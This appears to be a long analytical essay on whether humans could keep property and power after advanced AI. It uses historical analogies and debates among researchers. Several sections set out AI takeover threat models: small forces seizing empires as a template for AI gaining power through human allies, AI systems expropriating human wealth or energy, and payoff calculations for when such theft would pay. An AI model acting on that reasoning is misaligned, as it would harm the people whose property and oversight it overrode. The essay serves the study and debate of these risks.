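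Kuwait comes closer to that. Foreigners make up about two thirds of its population and do nearly all the work in private companies, while most citizens with jobs work for the government. Citizens pay no income tax and live comfortably. The foreign workers have far fewer rights, even though their labour is more useful. Kuwait's rulers look after citizens because they are members of the nation, whether or not anyone needs their work.

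But a ruler can take membership away. Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024, and the government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people. Living comfortably had not given citizens enough power to stop either measure.

Fear of rebellion seems to have led Oman's ruler to spend money on his people, as a need for taxes did elsewhere. In 1970 the country had oil money, a long-running rebellion in the south and only three modern schools. The sultan's son deposed him that year and spent heavily on schools, clinics and roads while fighting the rebels. He had beaten them by 1976. People whose work a ruler doesn't need can still make him spend money on them if they can threaten him. An AI police force and army might remove that threat too.

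### People and animals that nobody needs

Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose work it does not consider very valuable, including the disabled and especially the old. Although old people in the United States did not become more useful to employers, the share of them living in poverty fell from 35 per cent in 1959 to about 10 per cent in recent years, largely because of public pensions.

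Patel proposed that AI systems support humans as workers support pensioners. He points out that taxpayers support a millionaire retiree in Illinois because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse for them, not out of love. He wants AI systems to be in a similar position, with more to gain from obeying human laws than from leaving.

Horses suggest the opposite outcome. Their numbers in the United States collapsed between 1920 and 1960, while the number of tractors on American farms rose from roughly 250,000 to 4.7 million. Hardly anyone wished horses harm, but farmers bred fewer of them and sent many of the rest to slaughter. Feeding them had taken around a quarter of the country's cropland, which farmers could now use for something they could sell. The horse population later recovered to about 7 million because people like to ride, but that was still far fewer than work had supported.

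Duvenaud's more distant fear for humans resembles the horses' loss of their cropland. He imagines a small group of people living in luxury on an acre of land after the economy has doubled so many times that land or energy has become scarce. The same acre could be used to run millions of digital minds, so the people living on it might look criminally selfish.

Pensioners can vote, and in the United States they do so at much higher rates than the young. The workers who pay for pensions also have reason to protect them, since abolishing them would take away their parents' pensions and their own.

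Kinship can fail to protect people whom rulers no longer need. In the Scottish Highlands, clan chiefs traditionally treated their tenants as distant relatives, and a chief's power had depended on how many men he could bring to a fight. The British government crushed the last Highland rising in 1746 and took away the chiefs' private powers. Over the following century, many chiefs or their heirs evicted tenants to make room for more profitable sheep. Some landlords kept people on for a while to gather seaweed for the chemical industry or to fill army regiments, but became keener to remove them when those uses ended. The tenants had little else to protect them, since almost none could vote and no chief expected to become a tenant.

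| Group | Work needed? | Political power | Kin among those who decide? | Do those who decide expect to join the group? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American pensioners | Little | Votes | Yes | Yes | Large public transfers |
| Samurai in 1876 | Less than before | Former samurai in government | Yes | They already belonged to it | Compensation, then the end of class privileges |
| Highland tenants | Less than before | Almost none | By tradition | No | Many evictions |
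| American farm horses | Almost none | None | No | No | Numbers fell by nearly nine tenths |

Where humans would fit in this table depends on who would be paying for them. If a minority of humans owned the AI systems, they would have relatives and fellow citizens among the rest, who would still have votes. But few owners would expect to lose their fortunes and need the payments themselves. If AI systems controlled the wealth, they would also lack kinship as a reason to pay, unless training had given them something that worked like it. Taxpayers have a reason to support the old because they expect to grow old themselves, and Assadi hopes that fear of their own successors would similarly restrain AI systems.

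People may also keep paying because they watch one another. Trammell and Ho observe that when one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others in effect organise against the cheat, because their own taxes fund the courts that make everyone pay. Owners of AI could keep one another paying in this way indefinitely, even if none of them needed the people who receive the money. The arrangement could also break down if enough owners agreed to stop.

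For people who want a firmer guarantee, Trammell and Ho describe ways of giving them more control over the capital itself. A basic income gives them very little control, since they depend on the state to keep taxing and paying. Owning shares gives them votes in companies and dividends that do not pass through the state. The most extreme option would give each citizen a piece of valuable equipment with a switch that could shut it down. Workers can now stop production by going on strike, and the switch would let people do so even after nobody needed their work. The two economists admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly.

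The vote is the protection that humans would most clearly share with pensioners. But an election result takes effect only if the police and the army accept it, and until now both have been made up of people, who sometimes refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on protesters joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government with an obedient AI army would not have to worry about mutiny.

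## When the stronger party simply takes the property

Property also depends on the police and the army. Jan Kulveit points out that owning something usually means a government or company has a row for it in a database. The row protects the owner only if someone notices when others ignore it and is able and willing to stop them. In 1960 Fidel Castro's government seized American-owned businesses in Cuba, and a US commission later certified nearly 6,000 claims worth about $1.9 billion. The owners had good records, but sixty years later Cuba had paid none of the claims.

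Economists who expect humans to live on their investments after AGI usually assume that someone will keep enforcing human property rights. If AI systems became stronger than any human police force, humans could keep only what the AI systems had some reason to leave them. Past conquerors often had that much power over the people they conquered, and how much property they took varied widely.

### Small forces that seized empires

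*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three campaigns from the early sixteenth century to argue that AI could take over without first having more power than everyone else combined. People who doubt that AI could take over often assume otherwise. Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, acknowledges that he is not a historian.

| Commander | European force | Opponents | Local allies | Epidemic |
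|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | The Aztec empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Smallpox, from 1520 |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 | The Inca empire, which was larger | Some Inca generals and their forces | Yes, before he arrived |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Port cities around the Indian Ocean | Some | No |

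Weapons explain only part of the result. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder ran short. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico.

He guesses that the missing factor was experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for a century. Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, since each took an emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time.

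Local allies mattered at least as much. Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army that took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. Most of the rest came from cities that resented Aztec rule. But the Spanish ended up in charge, and they later broke their treaties with these allies. Kokotajlo thinks AI could gain power in a similar way, by advising one group of humans in a war against another and becoming the real ruler by the end.

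His critics, including Matthew Barnett, replied that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox killed the Aztec emperor's successor and many of the capital's defenders before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir, which started a civil war. Europeans conquered little of inland Africa until the late nineteenth century, when quinine protected them from malaria.

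Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had cut the defenders' strength by 90 per cent, the invaders would still have beaten opponents a thousand times their size, instead of ten thousand. This assumes that a society that loses nine tenths of its people is still a tenth as strong. It may be much weaker if the dead include its commanders and the survivors are fighting over the throne. The order of events in Mexico partly supports both sides. Cortés captured the emperor in 1519, before smallpox arrived, but he lost the capital and hundreds of men the following summer and retook it only after the epidemic.

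For a while Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He dropped this caveat after reading three long history books, and said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

He also denies having cherry-picked his cases, on the grounds that the conquistadors had few failures, but they had more than he allows. The conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. The Mapuche drove the Spanish out of southern Chile after 1598 and stayed independent until the nineteenth century. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, so his rivals kept their trade route through the Red Sea. The successes of Afonso, Cortés and Pizarro show that a small force can sometimes seize an empire, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed.

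Conquerors rarely took everything. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule and lost them only in 1948, to independent India. He told Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because ruling through familiar people made Mexico easier to run. Portable wealth was less safe. The Inca emperor Atahualpa, held prisoner by Pizarro, paid a ransom of roughly 6 tonnes of gold and 12 of silver, and the Spanish executed him anyway.

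Assadi also describes how the Mongols considered killing the people of northern China and turning their farms into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded the khan to tax them instead. Chinese records say he promised 500,000 ounces of silver a year, along with silk and grain. The Mongols spared the farmers because the farmers could pay. AI systems would have no such reason to spare humans whose work was worthless to them.

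### The Aboriginal Tasmanians

Assadi regards the colonisation of Tasmania as the most plausible case in which the stronger party gained by taking everything. In his account, rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its small population gradually lost skills, perhaps including fishing and making fire, though scholars dispute this. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no Tasmanian government to negotiate with. Settlers and Tasmanian family bands killed one another in scattered fights, and the British then moved the surviving Tasmanians to a penal colony, where most of them died.

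Historians commonly estimate that several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British settled there in 1803. The settlers wanted the open grassland where Aboriginal people hunted, because it suited sheep. By the early 1830s a few hundred Aboriginal people were left. The British sent about 200 of them to Flinders Island, and fewer than 50 were still alive there in 1847. Assadi calls the Tasmanians "basically extinct", but thousands of people in Tasmania today identify as Aboriginal, many of them descended from women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

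He also exaggerates when he says that negotiation was impossible. Between 1830 and 1834 George Augustus Robinson, working for the colonial government, learned some of the languages and talked most of the remaining bands into surrendering. The bands seem to have believed they would be able to return home. The colonists could have made a bargain, but by then they did not need to offer one they would keep.

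### What French nobles kept

The French nobility, the other example in the LessWrong exchange about capital and chimpanzees, did much better than the commenter implied. In 1967 the historian Robert Forster estimated from scattered local studies that nobles lost perhaps a fifth of their land during the Revolution. Around half of noble families lost some land, and a few lost nearly all of it.

The revolutionaries mainly confiscated the estates of nobles who had fled abroad. Some families kept their land by leaving a relative at home, and others bought it back through agents. But nobles lost their tax privileges and the dues that peasants owed them, which the government abolished without compensation in 1793. Nearly 1,200 nobles were officially executed during the Terror.

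Thomas Piketty later used inheritance records to follow noble families in Paris. People with noble names held about 50 per cent of the largest 0.1 per cent of estates in 1780 and 25 per cent in 1810. Their share recovered to between 40 and 45 per cent under the restored monarchy and its successor. The government helped in 1825 by granting nobles who had fled the Revolution, and their heirs, compensation nominally worth nearly a billion francs. By about 1900 the share had fallen to 10 per cent. Surnames are an imperfect guide to nobility, and Paris was not typical of France. But by these figures, nobles lost more of their share of the largest estates in a few decades of business growth than they had in the Revolution.

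The king's government had run out of money, bread was expensive after a bad harvest, and the revolt that followed put the nobles' enemies in power. No new technology was involved, so the case is evidence only about what happens to owners who lose control of the state.

### Why AI systems might leave human property alone

Assadi thinks AI systems would respect human property even if humans did no useful work. He asks why the other 49 American states do not take all the property in Alaska, worth about $1 trillion excluding what the federal government owns. They could change the Constitution to allow it, and they would win any war. He gives some weight to other Americans' concern for Alaskans, but he mainly argues that every other owner would wonder who was next. People who expected to lose what they built would stop building, so even owners who kept their property would find less to buy.

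Rough figures show why this is persuasive. Divided among all other Americans, Alaska's wealth would come to just under $3,000 each, while American households own about $500,000 per person on average. For someone with average wealth, taking Alaska is not worth it if it raises their own chance of losing everything by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

The same calculation works for AI systems. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, 1 − *h*. If the AI systems take the humans' share, they own everything, but doing so creates a probability *p* that newer AI systems will later take it all from them. Their expected share is then 1 − *p*, so they gain from the theft only if *p* is smaller than *h*. They would gain by taking 60 per cent of the world's wealth from humans even at a 50 per cent risk of losing everything, but would lose on average by taking 1 per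 cent at a 2 per cent risk.

This leaves out the cost of fighting and any damage to production, both of which make theft less attractive. It also implies that if AI systems earn wages and gradually dilute humans' share of the economy, as Beren Millidge expects, there is less to gain by robbing humans. The incentive is strongest early on, while humans still own nearly everything.

Assadi's estimate of *p* depends on AI systems expecting to become outdated. He told Filan to imagine three grades of AI, the weakest of which is still useful today. When the weakest systems stop being useful, they will have savings but no work, like the humans. They would therefore be foolish to help establish a rule that stronger parties may rob anyone who no longer works. The threat of a strike might restrain even the best systems, which have nothing to fear for themselves.

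His evidence that seizing property wrecks production comes from Russia. Under war communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. Assadi says industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent.

These figures agree fairly well with economic histories. Alec Nove's history of the Soviet economy puts the output of large factories in 1921 at 21 per cent of its 1913 level, and the output of all industry at 31 per cent. The grain harvest fell from 80 million tonnes in 1913 to 46 million in 1920 and 38 million in 1921, when there was a drought. But these comparisons start in 1913, so they include the effects of the First World War and of a civil war that cut factories off from coal, oil and cotton. Nobody can say exactly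 how much of the collapse was due to confiscation, but some of it clearly was, because peasants planted less once they knew that officials would take the surplus. Farming and industry recovered after 1921, when the government replaced the seizures with a tax and allowed trade again.

The Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it. Humans living on investments after AGI would be more like absentee landlords, and taking property from idle owners has often done little harm to production. The French revolutionaries seized and auctioned nearly all the Church's land. The economists Theresa Finley, Raphaël Franck and Noel Johnson found that, half a century later, farms were more productive in districts where more Church land had been sold.

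Japan went further after the Second World War. Under American occupation, the government made landlords sell their land at fixed prices, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless, as it had eroded the samurai's bonds. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46 per cent to 10 per cent, and the former tenants kept farming the land. In both countries the new owners had secure titles. Production seems to suffer when the people who do the work expect to lose what they produce. AI systems could rob humans without expecting to be robbed themselves if they could agree on where the robbery would stop.

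### Whose losses frighten other owners

Filan made much the same objection. AI systems could draw an obvious line between parties that do something useful and parties that do not, and exclude only the second group, which would include humans but no working AI. Assadi replied that working systems will one day be idle themselves, but that reply holds only if those systems expect the line to stay where it is. They might prefer a line between AI systems and humans, because no AI would cross it by becoming outdated.

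Assadi doubts that such a division is natural, since alliances might include both humans and AI systems. He explains why the dividing line would move by citing Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the lines beginning "First they came". Niemöller at first supported Hitler but turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

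Nazi Germany fits poorly with Assadi's argument, which predicts general panic among investors when a state takes one group's property. In the 1930s the state stripped around half a million Jews of their property, and many other Germans bought their businesses and houses cheaply. The laws defined the victims by ancestry, so most other owners had little reason to think their own property was in danger. The German economy grew quickly during those years, mainly for other reasons, and investors showed no sign of general panic.

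Fear of seizure spread beyond the victims in Portugal, in a case that Salib and Goldstein cite in *AI rights for human safety*. The Inquisition concentrated on rich merchants of Jewish descent and took all their assets. Foreigners who had lent money to a merchant were in no danger of arrest, but they could not get it back once he was in prison, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant.

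Humans might be safer if AI systems lent them money, rented land from them and owned companies jointly with them. An AI that robbed a human would then also be robbing the human's AI creditors and partners. Those AI systems would have a reason to object even if they didn't imagine themselves in the human's place.

Filan also objected that strong AI systems could run more copies of themselves on computers they took from weaker ones, whereas the other states cannot copy themselves by conquering Alaska. The strong systems might therefore be less worried about a strike. Assadi replied that computers are easier to break than land, so the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own data centres. Besides, small models may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive work, in which case the strong systems would have to rebuild what they had destroyed.

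Filan also worried that once one AI had tried to seize property, the others would have less reason to hold back. Each AI might have only a 0.5 per cent chance of trying, but if there were 200 of them acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 per cent. Assadi conceded that this was "somewhat concerning", but suggested that the other AIs might punish the thief to protect the whole system, as he thinks the United States should have punished settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

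### Alaska, Tasmania and the Cherokees

Assadi thinks Tasmania's history is a poor guide to what AI systems would do, because the technological gap between the British and the Tasmanians was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan pointed out that the gap between AI systems and humans will presumably become that large one day. Assadi agreed, but expects AI systems and humans to have shared a legal system for a very long time by then. In Assadi's view, Alaskans' property is safe because they hold it under the same laws as everyone else.

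Formally, though, the Tasmanians shared a legal system with the colonists. The British treated them as subjects of the Crown, and Governor George Arthur issued painted boards that showed a colonist hanging for the murder of an Aboriginal man. No colonist seems to have been hanged for such a murder. British law also didn't recognise the Tasmanians' rights to land, so a settler could take their hunting grounds without breaking any rule that protected his own farm.

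The Cherokees are a better test, because they joined the American system deliberately. President Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. This plan was a partly forced sale, as Assadi admits, but not total expropriation. The Cherokees cleared farms, wrote a constitution modelled on the American one and published a newspaper. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory.

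Georgia gave the Cherokees' land away by lottery, President Andrew Jackson's government pressed ahead with removal, and in 1838 soldiers drove out about 16,000 people, perhaps a quarter of whom died. Assadi considers the policy irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and later wars became more costly. But the lottery winners bore little of that cost, and they got farms with titles that their neighbours respected.

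A shared legal system therefore explains only part of the difference between Alaska and Tasmania. Alaskans can vote, have two senators and can sue in courts whose rulings the government obeys. They also resemble other Americans, and Filan remarked that his own position was similar to an Alaskan's. The Cherokees had treaties and a favourable judgment, but no votes in Congress and few neighbours who saw an attack on Cherokee farms as a threat to all farms.

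Humans would start in a stronger position than the Cherokees, who had to seek a place in someone else's legal system. Humans wrote the laws and run the courts, and they would be admitting AI systems into that legal system. This advantage would last as long as humans, or AI systems loyal to them, could enforce the courts' rulings.

### Peace that depends on trade

Assadi relies on AI systems' fear of one another, while Salib and Goldstein rely on what humans could sell. Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

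A treaty would not solve this, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Courts could enforce small contracts, though, such as one that exchanges computing time for a vaccine. Suppose each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and both can keep trading.

The paper leaves out that people, and perhaps AI systems, value future gains less than present ones. It says that including this would generally just mean that more deals were necessary. That is true only if future gains are valued nearly as much as present ones. If each deal has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, the expected total from peace is 3,000, and attacking is better. The chance would have to be below 0.06 per cent for peace to be the better choice. The numbers are invented, but an AI that expected human labour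 to become worthless would have good reason to think that the deals would end.

Humans could then still sell land and other resources, as Salib and Goldstein point out, but only until the AI systems had bought them. Salib and Goldstein think a shortage of chips would help keep human labour valuable, because people can work without them. But if energy is short, humans compete for it simply by staying alive, and AI systems would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

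Assadi's plan does not depend on human labour, but it needs many AI systems that differ in ability and cannot coordinate perfectly. Salib and Goldstein's plan could in principle work with only one AI system. Neither plan would restrain a single AI that could produce everything it needed by itself. Assadi puts the chance of AI software improving itself explosively, which could create such an AI, at 5 to 10 per cent. He gives a similar figure for the risk of human extinction or enslavement if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

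### Losing property by due process

An armed seizure might alarm other owners. Taxes and court procedures can also take someone's property, but with less alarm, because they follow general rules and leave everyone else's titles intact.

Salib and Goldstein worry that governments could tax AI systems so heavily that their property rights became meaningless. They take some comfort from foreign companies, which cannot vote but seldom face such taxes because countries profit from dealing with them. Humans could instead be the ones taxed this way. If they had lost control of the government and had nothing to sell, neither votes nor trade would protect them.

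The tax would not have to mention humans. Suppose every owner pays 6 per cent of their wealth each year. A family with $1 million that earns 4 per cent and spends $40,000 a year runs out of money in about 20 years. An AI-run company that earns 30 per cent pays the same rate and keeps growing. AI systems would have little reason to see the tax as a threat to property.

The United States took much of the remaining Native American land by legal means. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided tribal land into family plots and let the government sell the "surplus". Families at first paid no tax on their plots and could not sell them. When officials removed these protections, many owners could not pay the tax, and counties auctioned their land. Others sold to speculators, who often cheated them. Native American holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Most of the loss came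 from the sale of surplus land.

Complicated rules can do similar damage. The LessWrong essayist illustrated this danger with nobles ruined through legal loopholes. A loyal AI lawyer could help, but a poor owner's lawyer might have far less computing power than the other side's.

Something close to this happened to the Māori in New Zealand. The Treaty of Waitangi guaranteed them their land in 1840, but from 1865 a special court turned their shared rights into individual titles that settlers could buy. Any claimant could start a case, and everyone else with rights to the land had to attend or risk losing them. Hearings could last for months in distant towns. Families went into debt to pay for surveyors, lawyers and lodging, then sold land to repay the debts, sometimes the land they had come to defend.

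Māori owned about four fifths of the North Island in 1860 and roughly a quarter by 1911. The government had confiscated some of the land after the wars of the 1860s, but the court and the sales that followed accounted for much of the remaining loss. Māori men had been able to vote for their own members of parliament since 1867, but those members held only four of more than seventy seats.

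## Why threatened elites did or did not stop new technology

Māori voters held only four of more than seventy parliamentary seats, so they could not stop the land court. European landowners were far better placed to stop steam power, because they ran the governments that could have banned factories or refused permission for railways. Some of those governments resisted, while others let the new industries grow. The reasons they differed matter for judging whether humans would foresee and prevent a loss of power to AI.

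### When it pays to block a technology

People often fight technologies that threaten their income. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* gives the example of a monastery on Murano, near Venice, which earned a lot from hand-copied books and so had a motive to oppose the printing press. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, also feared for their living. Neither the monks nor the Luddites had the political power to stop the machines.

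In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why a group with the power to block a new technology would ever do so. The group could instead let the new industry grow and tax it, which might well bring in more than the old industry had. They answer that the technology may also take away the group's power to tax. Nobody can reliably promise compensation for that loss, because whoever takes over can stop paying. The Japanese government did repay the bonds it owed the samurai, but former samurai were running that government.

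In their model, a ruler owns the only factory and a rival has a better machine. The ruler can ban the machine, or can allow it and tax the rival, who will then put the old factory out of business. Let *q* be the ruler's chance of keeping power after a ban and *s* the chance after allowing the machine. Holding power is worth *T*, the old factory earns *P*, the tax on the rival would bring in *R*, and enforcing a ban costs *C*. On average, a ban leaves the ruler with *qT* + *P* − *C*, and allowing the machine leaves the ruler with *s*(*T* + *R*). The ruler therefore bans it if:

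(*q* − *s*) × *T* > *sR* − *P* + *C*

The left side is the expected loss from a weaker hold on power, and the right side is what the ruler would gain from the better machine. A simplified version is easier to apply outside the model. An elite blocks a technology when:

added chance of losing power × value of power > the elite's share of the extra output

Suppose power is worth 100 to the ruler, and allowing the machine cuts the ruler's chance of keeping power from 0.9 to 0.6. The expected loss is 0.3 × 100, or 30. The ruler also has a 0.6 chance of collecting 50 in tax on the extra output, which is worth 30, but loses 10 in profits, for a net gain of 20. Since the loss is larger than the gain, the ruler blocks the machine.

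If a foreign rival already has such machines and may invade a country that falls behind, blocking them is dangerous too, and leaves the ruler with only a 0.7 chance of keeping power. Adopting the machine then adds only 0.1 to the ruler's risk of losing power, which lowers the expected loss to 10, so the ruler adopts it.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, add that both the weakest and the most secure rulers tend to allow new technology. The table below applies their formula to a technology that raises output by 10 per cent but cuts the ruler's advantage over challengers to a third. The last two columns show the chance of keeping power multiplied by the output the ruler can tax, counting today's output as 100.

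| Ruler's advantage over challengers | Chance of keeping power if ruler blocks | Chance if ruler adopts | Value of blocking | Value of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 40 | 55 |
| Slight | 70% | 60% | 70 | 66 |
| Moderate | 100% | 70% | 100 | 77 |
| Very strong | 100% | 100% | 100 | 110 |

A ruler with no advantage over challengers has to adopt new technology, because citizens will otherwise choose a challenger who would. A very secure ruler can adopt it without danger and tax the proceeds. Rulers in between block it, because they are safe now and might not be safe after adopting it.

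In this version, a foreign threat changes fewer rulers' decisions. Suppose a ruler who adopts the technology has an 11 in 12 chance of escaping invasion, and one who blocks it has a 10 in 12 chance. A ruler with a slight advantage now does better by adopting (about 60, against 58 for blocking), but a ruler with a moderate advantage still blocks.

In the model in Krusell and Ríos-Rull's *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996), the people who profited from the last new technology oppose the next one. They have enough political influence to get it prohibited, and innovation resumes only as they drop out of the economy. This repeats with each generation of innovators, producing a long cycle of growth and stagnation.

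### Railways and factories

Acemoglu and Robinson's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century Europe. The industry figures in this table are per head, with Britain in 1900 set at 100.

| Country | Railway track in 1850 (km) | Industry in 1860 | Industry in 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14,518 | 21 | 126 |
| Britain | 9,797 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | 5,856 | 15 | 85 |
| Habsburg Empire | 1,357 | 11 | 32 |
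| Russia | 501 | 8 | 20 |

In the Habsburg Empire, which covered Austria, Hungary and much of central Europe, Emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". He and his officials also discouraged large factories, because they expected factory workers to spread revolutionary ideas. In Russia, the government of Tsar Nicholas I, whose reign began with a revolt by army officers in 1825, also feared that industry would collect discontented workers in the cities and that railways would let them travel.

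Britain and France then defeated Russia in the Crimean War, which ended in 1856. The next tsar, Alexander II, concluded that a backward country was easy to attack. He freed the serfs, brought in Western-style courts and started a large railway programme, and by 1900 Russia had more than 50,000 kilometres of track. Nicholas I's fears proved reasonable in October 1905, when railway workers began the general strike that forced Nicholas II to grant an elected parliament.

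British landowners mostly chose to take money from railway companies rather than block them. The House of Lords rejected the London and Birmingham Railway's bill in 1832 but passed it the following year, after the company had offered landowners more money. Acemoglu and Robinson think the aristocracy could be relaxed about new technology because the Lords protected its interests until the early twentieth century. In Germany, the Junkers protected their position by allying with industrialists.

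Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations speculative, and some of the history fits them badly. Nicholas overruled most of his ministers in 1842 to build a railway from St Petersburg to Moscow. The Austrian state began building lines itself in the early 1840s, several years before the revolution of 1848 that is supposed to have changed its policy. Germany had nearly 6,000 kilometres of track by 1850, before the Junkers allied with industry, even though the Prussian authorities had at first been suspicious of railways. Germany was then divided into dozens of states, and a ruler who refused a railway might see it built through a neighbouring state instead, which probably helps to explain the difference.

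Britain is also a weak test because rents kept rising until the 1870s, so landowners had little reason to resist industry even if they cared only about money. By the time cheap grain and a wider electorate threatened their position, the railways and factories had existed for decades and millions of people depended on them. Landowners were the most secure elite in the table, but they lost their dominance because they had not felt threatened early enough to act.

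There is good evidence that Francis and Nicholas feared revolution. It is harder to say how much of their countries' backwardness this fear caused, since Russia was also poor and had few skilled workers. Both dynasties had lost power anyway by the end of 1918.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Writers who think a society can give up a dangerous technology often mention Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, Japanese smiths soon copied them, and warlords used thousands of them in the civil wars that followed. The Tokugawa shoguns, who won those wars, brought the main gunsmiths under government control from 1607 and restricted what they could make. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan's warriors had deliberately gone back to the sword, partly because a gun let a peasant kill a samurai.

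Most historians now think Perrin exaggerated. The shogun's army used guns against rebels at Shimabara in 1637–38, and lords kept units of gunners long afterwards. The historian David Howell has shown that villagers owned large numbers of guns, usually with official permission, to keep boar and deer off their crops. Gun production fell partly because demand for weapons drops when wars end. But the guns hardly improved. In 1850 most Japanese gunners still had matchlocks, which they fired with a burning cord, much as their ancestors had in the sixteenth century.

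Japan therefore controlled guns and let the technology stagnate, but it never gave them up. This was safe for the shoguns because nobody tried to invade Japan for more than two centuries. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly interpret the shoguns' tight limits on foreign trade as caution by a regime that wanted to last. The limits became dangerous after Britain defeated China in 1842 and American warships reached Tokyo Bay in 1853. The Mamluks had faced the same problem earlier, when they could destroy their own sultan's gunmen but could not defeat the Ottoman gunmen.

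Japan's new leaders then industrialised in a way that protected their own position. They left much of the industry to a few rich families close to the government, and wrote a constitution on the Prussian model that looked representative but kept power with a small group. The shoguns before them had also started to modernise, but still lost power in 1868. The foreign threat gave the shoguns a reason to adopt new technology, but did not make it safe for them to do so.

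### Aristocrats as individuals

In these models, an elite acts like a single person choosing what is best for it. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, where Assadi works, objects that aristocrats acted as individuals. In theory they could have joined together to hold back industry, and might have kept their dominance for a few more decades. But many of them benefited from industrialization. A duke with coal under his fields had good reason to want steam engines, even if they weakened the aristocracy as a whole.

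Barnett also thinks it was good that they did not resist. Most of the new wealth did not come at their expense, and nearly everyone else eventually gained. He thinks humans should likewise accept a smaller share of wealth and power, as long as AI systems gain theirs lawfully and peacefully. He would object if AIs seized power violently, stole people's wealth or made the planet uninhabitable. He wants faster AI development because he expects it to bring medical advances that could save billions of lives.

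He is right that some aristocrats gained, but he gives them too much credit for how they did it. Few became industrialists, and those who prospered mostly owned coal or land that other people needed. His claim that someone can gain while their class declines is still true, and it applies to humans even if only human interests count. The owners in Beren Millidge's argument also grew richer as their share shrank, but this assumes they could keep what they owned.

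The claim that the aristocracy's decline was good for most people is harder to apply to AI. Most people in 1800 were not aristocrats, so when workers and manufacturers gained influence at the landlords' expense, far more people gained than lost. If humanity as a whole is in the aristocrats' position, there are no other humans to benefit. AI systems would gain instead, and their gains could make up for human losses only if AI systems have interests that count morally.

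Barnett expects advanced AI systems to have complex preferences of their own, and thinks it would be wrong to discount those preferences because the minds that hold them are not biological. He compares AI systems to children, whom parents allow to grow up and take over. One commenter asked whether this was "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over" and, if so, whether Barnett would hand over all his possessions. The criticism is a little unfair, because Barnett's principle would protect even AI systems that never gained any power. But someone who doubts that AI systems have morally important preferences has no reason to accept his conclusion.

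A similar dispute arose over the enclosures, in which Parliament let English landowners fence off common land, mostly between about 1760 and 1830. One participant cited them as a case of an elite enriching itself by impoverishing ordinary people. Another replied that living standards later rose for every class. The first answered that many who lost their land stayed poor until they died, and that AI could also create more winners than losers if the winners were "a trillion AIs and a handful of humans".

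Another critic questioned whether AI systems would get rich the way industrial workers and manufacturers did. The aristocrats' share fell because other people earned money, whereas an AI that anyone can copy would earn little more than its running costs. Barnett replied that freed slaves also started with almost nothing and supported themselves by working. He added that regulation might make new AI systems expensive to create, which would keep their wages up. Under such rules, human governments would decide how fast humanity's share declined.

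### The calls to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026 many employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow their own industry. In a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they wanted preparations, not an immediate slowdown. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other co-founders. The list soon grew to 1,324 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

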